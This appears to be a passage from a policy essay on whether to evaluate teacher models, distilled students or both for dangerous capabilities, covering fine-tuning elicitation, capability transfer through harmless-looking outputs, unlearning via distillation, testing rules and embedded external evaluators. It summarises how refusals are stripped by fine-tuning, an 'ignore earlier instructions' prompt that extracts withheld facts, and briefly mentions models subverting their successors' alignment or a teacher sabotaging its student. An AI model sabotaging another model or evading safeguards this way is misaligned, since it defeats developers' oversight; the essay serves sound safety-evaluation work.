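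Elicitation made little difference to hacking, since the original model had never refused these tasks and browsing seldom helped. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be risky against a monitored live system.

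The gap between ordinary and elicited scores can therefore be large in one subject and almost zero in another. A company that found a 15-point gap in biology could not estimate S's elicited hacking score by adding 15 points to its ordinary one.

Wallace and colleagues' tests probably did not find the maximum capability of gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools simple, and that more pretraining on biology might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. Their work is an example to follow when testing the student, but because they did not compare gpt-oss with a teacher, it doesn't show how the student's latent ability relates to the teacher's.

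### Dangerous ability from harmless-looking answers

A company might try to keep T's dangerous knowledge out of S by removing every dangerous answer from the training data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, give reason to doubt that this is enough. They trained open models on a frontier model's harmless-looking answers and then tested them on eight weapons-related tasks. Their main measure is the share of the gap between the two models that training closes:

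share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 8B closed 24.7%. When trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, the 70B model closed 71.1%. That figure uses the older Claude's score as the target, so it understates how far the student remained behind its actual teacher. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers achieved little or made the model worse.

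In a separate comparison, training on harmful data closed 50.9% of the gap, and training on harmless data closed 33.7%, so leaving out the harmful material prevented only about a third of the gain.

Closing 38.8% of the gap to T, which scores 70, would raise a base model from 20 to about 39. A model that began at 40 would reach about 52, over the threshold, even if the company had filtered out every dangerous example. This is only an illustration, because the experiment covered one narrow field. It also relied on an AI grader, although the grader's preferences matched those of human experts in 88% of comparisons.

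It is unclear whether the training brought out latent ability or taught something new. A latent ability should emerge after a few good examples, and on some tasks the student stopped improving after about 500 examples. On others it was still improving at 10,000, which looks more like teaching. Stronger teachers produced better results, but that fits both explanations, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that good demonstrations brought out more ability than mediocre ones.

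### When distillation removes an ability

Distillation can also fail to transfer a dangerous ability to the student. Developers sometimes try to delete knowledge from a trained model (unlearning), but the usual methods mostly suppress it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a new model is distilled from one whose knowledge has been suppressed.

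Their first experiment used small models that had learned English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous ability. It had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a separate model that never saw Korean.
2. They trained a copy of the bilingual model to match that model's output probabilities.
3. They trained a fresh student, starting from random weights, to match the same probabilities.
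4. They fine-tuned all three models on Korean and measured how quickly each learned it.

After the matching, the copy and the fresh student behaved almost identically. But the copy relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary tests can miss latent ability, because the two models differed only in what remained in their weights.

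In practice, a company has no model that never learned the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability in the original model with standard unlearning methods, then distilled that model into a fresh student. The ability was much harder to retrain into the student than into its teacher, though the advantage was smaller where the original unlearning had worked poorly.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried a compromise in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher:

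θ = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the teacher the noise replaces. A larger α made relearning slower but required more computation to repair the model. At its strongest, the method worked as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker for a 2-billion-parameter model with knowledge of biology and hacking. Relearning was slower, but the model lost nearly five points on a general knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

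*DUET* (2026) reports a related result for a teacher model that was prompted to withhold facts about Harry Potter. A command to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on those facts from 4.5 to 37.6, but raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is weaker evidence of removal than Lee and colleagues' relearning tests, because resisting a prompt is much easier than resisting fine-tuning.

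These results are compatible with the finding about harmless-looking answers because the experiments used different kinds of teachers and students. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had stopped displaying the unwanted ability, and the student started from random or damaged weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a teacher with its knowledge intact and students that had already learned a great deal elsewhere. A company that wants S to lack T's biological knowledge should therefore suppress that knowledge in a copy of T before the copy teaches S, which is a stronger precaution than filtering T's answers.

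### What the teacher's score indicates

T's score of 70 is a reason to worry about S. A student trained by a knowledgeable teacher may have learned parts of the subject that its ordinary answers don't show, and fine-tuning might connect them. If T had scored 20, the company would have less reason to expect this.

A low score for the teacher would not rule out a hidden capability in the student, because the student may have abilities it didn't learn from the teacher. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on Llama 7B's mediocre answers, the models ended up better than Llama 7B because the training had brought out some of the ability they already had.

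T's score can also serve as a rough ceiling for S. If S gets its dangerous knowledge only from T, it will usually still score below T after elicitation, as in Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiment. But this comparison is fair only if the company has elicited both models equally hard. If T scored 70 on an ordinary test but would score 80 after fine-tuning, 70 is too low a ceiling for a fine-tuned S. An attacker can also push S past T by adding tools or data that T never had, as a company can when it trains a student beyond its teacher.

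How the company made S affects how much T's score reveals.

| How the company made S | Likely latent ability | Value of T's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned from T and retrained | High, since S keeps many of T's weights | A strong warning |
| Trained from random weights on T's filtered answers | Probably lowest, but not zero | A weaker warning |
| Built on a separate base model, then trained on T's answers | Depends on both the base model and T | Incomplete without tests of the base model |

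The first row is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not prune their models. Their copied models relearned quickly, and generally faster when they kept more of the original weights. Pruning differs from random damage because developers try to keep the most useful parts. It might happen to remove the dangerous knowledge, but the company shouldn't assume so without a fine-tuning test.

A student trained from random weights has no earlier knowledge to recover, so its latent ability must come from its training data. Filtering that data helps, but harmless chemistry or biology material may still give the student much of the background that a dangerous task requires.

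If S was built from a separate base model, the company can give that base model the same fine-tuning as S, as a control. If the base model rises to 52 and S to 55, most of the dangerous ability did not come from T. If the base model reaches only 30, T's lessons probably account for much of the difference. S can reach 55 in both cases, but the control helps the company decide whether to change the base model or the lessons.

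### Matching the tests to the access

The company should test S under the conditions that its users, or a thief, could create. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging a model with published weights by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, and a hosted model by how it performs as deployed. It comes from the research organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes its models' weights and so has an interest in workable rules.

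| Access to S | Tests that fit |
|---|---|
| Hosted, with no fine-tuning | A version that doesn't refuse, with good tools and repeated attempts |
| Hosted, with a fine-tuning service | The same tests, plus fine-tuning through that service |
| Published weights | Fine-tuning with a capable attacker's data and budget |
| Weights stolen from the company | The same fine-tuning tests, used to choose security for the weights |

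If the company publishes S's weights, it should treat S as a 55-point model, because one professional team can fine-tune it and post the result for everyone to download. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower ordinary score than a hosted one. If fine-tuning reliably added 15 points, an elicited score of 50 would correspond to an ordinary score of 35, and S, with an ordinary score of 40, would be over the threshold. The gpt-oss results suggest that the gain varies too much between subjects for a fixed correction, so the company should measure it.

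If S is only hosted, users cannot retrain it, but they might get around its refusals and give it tools, so testing only the finished product is too weak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes levels of access for outside evaluators, from sending questions, possibly to a version without refusals, to full access that includes fine-tuning. Evaluators also need enough time to use that access. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time for serious fine-tuning.

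A light fine-tuning test is still worthwhile for a hosted S. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and millions of users may find a prompt that the testers missed. If S reaches 55 after fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations, the company should assume that such a prompt might exist. If S needs thousands of specialist examples, customers of the hosted model probably can't get it to 55, and the result matters mainly for protecting the weights.

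According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners for testing, then offered hosted access, and published the weights last. This order gives a developer time to find latent abilities while it can still withhold the weights, which it can't take back once people have downloaded them.

### Whether another public model would do as well

Developers can object that anyone able to fine-tune the student model could start from another public model instead. If so, withholding the student would inconvenience honest users without stopping an attacker.

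Publishing S, like stealing it, adds little danger if the best public alternative also reaches 55 after the same fine-tuning. This objection has become more plausible as open models have caught up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's closed frontier models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open models performed comparably.

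But a company can rely on the objection only if it elicits the alternatives as thoroughly as S. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that they had not fine-tuned, and acknowledged that this underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities. The comparison probably made gpt-oss appear to add more danger than it did, so the error did not favor release. A company that compared an ordinary S with a fine-tuned rival would make the opposite error and could miss a real increase in danger.

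Two models with equal scores can also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models require considerable computation and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps some attackers from using them. Publishing a student with the same elicited score as a much larger public model could therefore give more people access to the ability.

Small additions can accumulate too. Suppose the strongest public model reaches 46 after fine-tuning, and developers then release models that reach 49, 52 and 55. Each developer could call its three-point addition minor, but together the releases raise the best public score past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this pattern. A company should therefore compare S's elicited score with the threshold itself as well as with the best public alternative.

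## Rules for choosing the model to evaluate

The company in the example now has three scores: 70 for T, 40 for S, and 55 for S after fine-tuning. It has them only because it chose to run all three tests. A safety policy has to settle in advance which models the company tests and what each result implies for the others. Developers, lawmakers and researchers favor versions of five rules, though seldom in so pure a form:

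- Release rule: test a model before making it available outside the company, and test no others.
- Teacher rule: test the teacher, and treat every student as having the teacher's score.
- Two-model rule: test both, and protect each according to how it could cause harm.
- Strongest-model rule: fully test the most capable model in a family, and fully test the others only when they show signs of a relevant change.
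- Developer rule: place duties on any company that develops AI on a large enough scale, covering everything it trains, stores or uses.

Five cases bring out the differences:

- Writer: T scores 70 and only writes training data. S scores 40, runs on the company's servers and has no latent ability worth worrying about.
- Agent: the models are the same, but T also works inside the company as a research agent with tools.
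- Open student: the company publishes the weights of S, which scores 40 as released and 55 after fine-tuning.
- Stronger student: T scores 45, and S scores 55 after extra training in biology.
- Deleted teacher: T scores 70, teaches a hosted S that scores 40, and is gone after three months.

The table shows what happens if a company follows each rule to the letter.

| Case | Release rule | Teacher rule | Two-model rule | Strongest-model rule | Developer rule |
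|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Nobody tests T, so its security is a guess | Company guards T but restricts S needlessly | Company guards T and gives S ordinary filters | Company tests T and gives S a quick check | Company reports what it knows about both |
| Agent | Nobody tests T before it gets tools | Company tests T but restricts S needlessly | Company also limits and monitors T's work | Company retests T if new tools count as a change | Company also reports giving T tools |
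| Open student | Company finds the 55 only if it fine-tunes S | Company treats S as a 70 and withholds it | Company fine-tunes S and finds the 55 | Company misses the 55 unless publishing weights triggers a retest | Company reports the release, but may not have found the 55 |
| Stronger student | Company finds the 55 | Company treats S as a 45 and misses the danger | Company finds the 55 | Company finds the 55 only if the extra training triggers a retest | Company reports the 55 if it has looked for it |
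| Deleted teacher | Nobody ever tests T | Company tests T, then restricts S for as long as it sells it | Company guards T until deletion and keeps the results | Company keeps T's results but cannot repeat the tests | Company may delete T before its next report |

### Testing only what the company releases

A released model can reach millions of customers, including people the company knows nothing about, so most opportunities for misuse begin at release. Outsiders can also see and date a release, which makes a rule tied to it easy to enforce. Google DeepMind's testing deadline and the EU's market test both work roughly this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. He now also proposes audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits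 on AI that improves itself.

The release rule leaves T untested no matter how the company uses it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The rule also wastes effort on minor releases, since a company that sells eight nearly identical versions of S has to test all eight in full.

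A developer can get around this rule by disputing what counts as a release. It might call a rollout to fifty business partners a research preview, or keep the teacher formally in-house while the student passes hard questions to it. Defining release as giving any outsider the teacher's answers, directly or through another product, would cover both cases.

### Applying the teacher's result to every student

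One test of the teacher can cover any number of students, and if the teacher is dangerous, applying its result to them usually errs on the side of caution. The company also learns about the teacher before using it to train students. No developer seems to follow this rule in full. OpenAI follows the lenient half by ordinarily exempting students of models below its High threshold. New York's deleted distillation clause was closer to the strict half, since it brought students under the law because of their teachers.

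The rule fails when the student model overtakes the teacher or refuses less often. When the teacher is dangerous, the waste comes more from needless restrictions than from needless tests. For example, biologists using a harmless student model would face filters designed for a model 30 points stronger.

A company could get around the rule by having T teach a third model, M, which scores 48, and then having M teach S. The company would name M as the teacher, and S would inherit a passing score. To prevent this, the rule would have to trace S's training data back to every model that wrote some of it and use the highest score. But the public web now contains so much AI-written text that an unlimited search would make almost every new model a student of the strongest public ones. It would be more practical to trace only data that the company generated or bought for training.

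### Testing both models

The two-model rule lets a company use T's score to decide on security and staff access, and S's score to decide how to filter customers' requests. OpenAI's stage reviews are the closest existing practice. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company also required an alignment evaluation before deploying Astra more broadly internally.

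A single score per model is still not enough, because a model's ability and its safeguards can each be good or bad. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that companies test every frontier model twice. The first test uses a version that complies with every request it is able to answer, and estimates what someone could do after defeating the safeguards. The second uses the model with its safeguards on, and measures how well they work. The two results have four possible combinations:

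| Ability before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Hosting and publishing the weights are both likely safe |
| Not dangerous | Weak | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous | Strong | Hosting may be safe with restrictions; publishing the weights is not |
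| Dangerous | Weak | No deployment until the safeguards are stronger |

S belongs in one of the top two rows while the company hosts it. If the company publishes the weights, the relevant measure of ability is S's score of 55 after fine-tuning, so S belongs in the bottom half of the table. Publication is unsafe there even if S reliably refuses. T may well be in the bottom row, because the company had little reason to train it to refuse. By this reasoning, T needs filters before employees use it, as well as secure weights.

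The second row matters to a company that makes many students. Weak refusals in a harmless S do little damage, but they show that the company's safety training doesn't work well, and the next student may not be harmless.

The company cannot use T's score as S's score without safeguards, because removing every safeguard from S would not turn it into T. Bowen and colleagues note that a version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, the company has to build one for the test. If S is distilled, the company could save a copy after distillation and before refusal training.

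Bowen and colleagues reviewed published safety reports and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example of testing both. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, even though customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model on any data they liked. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining how often it refused. A company could easily exploit such a vague term, because a model that still refuses a third of the dangerous questions will look less capable than it is.

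The two-model rule requires the most testing. A company with a dozen specialist teachers would have to test each one for knowledge of pathogens, even a model trained to translate poetry, unless the rule allows a quick check to screen out such models first.

It also gives companies a reason to deny that a teacher is a finished model. A company could call T a research checkpoint, keep its training run nominally open, and postpone the test indefinitely while T generates training data for one student after another. The label might be accurate, since Meta's Behemoth was still in training when its students were released. A rule based on use would avoid this dispute by requiring a test once T's output trains or grades another model, or once employees rely on T for real work, whatever the company calls it. The company should also have to test the version that teaches the student. Otherwise it could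 test T in March, add the biology data in April, and start generating training data for S in May.

### Testing the strongest model and watching for change

Skilled testers are scarce, so it makes sense to concentrate on the most capable model in a family. The EU's Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's use of reference models are both based on this reasoning. Similarly, in a template that METR wrote for companies behind the frontier, intensive tests begin only when any condition on a list no longer holds. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators might need only basic access to a minor update.

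The "strongest" model must be the one most capable in the dangerous field being evaluated, and general benchmarks may not show which model that is. The list of changes that trigger a retest is just as important, and should include publishing the weights, adding tools, further reinforcement learning, and training on new data in a dangerous field. If the list covered only benchmark scores, publishing a student model's weights would not trigger a retest.

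Developers can avoid a retest by splitting a large improvement into small updates. Suppose a company must retest S when its score on a quick check rises by at least 5 points from the previous version. Four updates of 4 points each would take S from 40 to 56 without a retest. If the company instead had to measure the change from the last fully tested version, the second update would trigger a retest because S would have risen 8 points, to 48.

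To get a rough sense of the testing time involved, suppose a company trains T, which scores 70, and eight students in a year. A full set of tests takes 20 working days and is always accurate. Each student has a 16% chance of reaching 50, the figure calculated earlier for students that typically score 30 points below their teacher, so on average about 1.3 of the eight will be dangerous. Under the strongest-model rule, the company gives each student a two-day check that flags 80% of dangerous students and 10% of safe ones. It then runs the full tests on the flagged students.

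| Rule | Working days of testing | Dangerous students missed | Safe students restricted | Does the company test T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 160 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Teacher | 20 | 0 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Two-model | 180 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Strongest-model | 70 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |

Adding T to the release rule takes only 20 more days, because a company usually has fewer teachers than products. The strongest-model rule takes 110 fewer days than testing everything, but misses a dangerous student about once every four years. That might be tolerable for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but would be much harder to accept for published weights. The zeros in the table also depend on the false assumption that full tests are perfect.

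### Placing duties on the developer

The developer rule regulates the company that owns both the teacher and the student, which avoids having to choose between them. The main proposal is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much this year. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration.

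They argue that a model is a poor unit for regulation because its boundaries keep shifting. Developers fine-tune, combine and extend existing models, so lawmakers struggle to define a new model. Compute thresholds raise further questions, including whether the compute spent on synthetic data counts. S's status in Europe depends on the answer to that question. Small models can also be very capable. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was probably well below the usual compute threshold, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

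Some dangers also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that has a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each model alone might reveal no danger, even though the agent could query the weaker model. None of the other four rules deals with this. A company that tested T and S separately, as the two-model rule requires, could still miss what they can do together.

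The proposal compares AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Regulators therefore supervise the bank as an institution, whereas they can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company that loses control of its internal monitoring is more like the bank.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to particular duties, but one of their examples fits T well. A developer would regularly report major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially raise the risk of severe harm. These duties would cover T even if the company called it a research checkpoint.

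A report due every six months could still omit a teacher model that was deleted after three, since the company would no longer be storing it. The duty to disclose major decisions might cover the decision to train it. A simpler fix would be to require each report to list the models deleted since the previous report.

METR has tried a voluntary version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies provided their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to run periodically rather than with each release. It would cover T if T was the company's most capable model, but it might not cover a specialist teacher with unusual knowledge of pathogens.

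Supporters of other approaches see advantages in looking at models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. This case is weaker now because compute has become harder to count since distillation and reinforcement learning spread. But spending is also ambiguous, for example when dividing the salary of an engineer who works on both AI and advertising. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability-based trigger would reward companies for not investigating their own models, since the law would not cover a company that never finds a danger.

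They consider two objections to their proposal. One is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply, convincingly, that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

The other objection, that the rule leaves out dangerous models from smaller companies, is more serious. At the prices assumed earlier, training T and S and generating the lessons cost about $370 million. The company would fall outside the sample law unless it spent about $630 million more on research, even though its T is over the threshold for biological danger. A small firm that copied S by training on its answers would spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, and suggest making society more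 resilient to misuse.

The developer rule also leaves much of the original question open, because a regulator that knows which company to supervise still has to decide whether to ask for tests of T, S or both. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach must deal with many of the same issues, and argue only that it can do so without first defining a model. They also consider a mixed design, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 partly follows this design.

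OpenAI favors a similar scope. Lehane wants mandatory federal rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", with obligations proportionate to capabilities and risks. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering another version, in which a government-supervised industry body would write binding rules for every frontier developer. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. The advocacy group ARI argues that companies can't be left to set their own standards, because each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

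### When to test

A rule that names the right model can still require the test too late. If the teacher writes training data for the student in June and the company tests the teacher in September, any sabotage is already in the student. Sensible deadlines for testing the teacher include before training continues past a danger point, before it teaches or grades another model, before employees use it, and before it gets new tools. The deadline for testing the student is before release if the company hosts it, and well before release if the company publishes the weights, to leave time for fine-tuning tests.

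Anthropic has adopted a delay that doesn't depend on release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow. Teaching S might count as such a use, though S is weaker than T and the delay is mainly meant to slow AI that improves itself. Fourteen days would be enough for quick tests of T, but OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its result for Astra.

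OpenAI has proposed an even earlier, industry-wide checkpoint. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

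OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, the form of pretraining loss that its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, L:

perplexity = e^L

A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If T has a loss of 1.9 and S a loss of 2.2, their perplexities are 6.7 and 9.0, so a threshold at 7 would apply to T but not to S. Developers can forecast loss fairly well from a model's size and training data, so they could apply the threshold before T exists.

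The proposal is therefore a variant of the strongest-model rule. Like any threshold on pretraining loss, it would miss what S learns from T after pretraining. A company could also stop pretraining just above a perplexity of 7 and add the missing ability with reinforcement learning. Companies would have to agree on which text to use and how to divide it into tokens, because both affect the measured perplexity.

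Constantin notes that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes the proposal's current effect, but an agreed measurement would be useful even before anyone agreed on a limit.

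### Who sees the results and what evaluators need

Customers can check some of what a company reports about the student model by using it. Nobody outside the company can check the teacher this way, so its results need an independent reader more than the student's do. But publishing everything would be unwise. A detailed report that the teacher can design new pathogens would show thieves which weights to steal, and it might reveal training methods to competitors.

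Bowen and colleagues suggest giving approved government bodies detailed methods and results, and telling the public at least whether a model had crossed each threshold. For T and S, a public report could state that S had an unreleased teacher, that the company tested T, and whether T was over the threshold. Readers could then ask why S was safe, but the report would not reveal the information T contains.

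Outside evaluators need more than a connection to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which they match to standards in the EU's Code of Practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internals | Substantial | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
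| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes, or cases where deployment depends on the result |

A hosted S with a safe teacher might need only AL1. T is a candidate for AL3, as is an S whose weights the company plans to publish. With deeper access, an evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses, leak what it learned, or carry trade secrets from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, logs, temporary accounts and rooms on their own premises.

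Evaluators of a distilled model also need a list of the models that wrote or graded S's training data, with the versions used and the test results for each. Without this list, they could examine S thoroughly and never learn that T existed. Early access to the product doesn't solve this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates, but all of these were versions of the model it was about to sell.

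Placing evaluators inside the company is the most promising way to get access to the teacher model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would work within the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment during training, testing and internal use. Such attempts would include a teacher sabotaging its student. A second organization, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

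The scope of OpenAI's safety pilot with Apollo is already in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the program but reached the same conclusion. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

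If Meinke is right, a company could satisfy an embedded evaluator with access to S's training while using T as the teacher elsewhere in the company. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is how the dispute became known. METR had less freedom to do this in its risk report, because the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. If evaluators are not allowed to see an unreleased teacher, their public statement saying so may be the only sign outsiders get that it exists.
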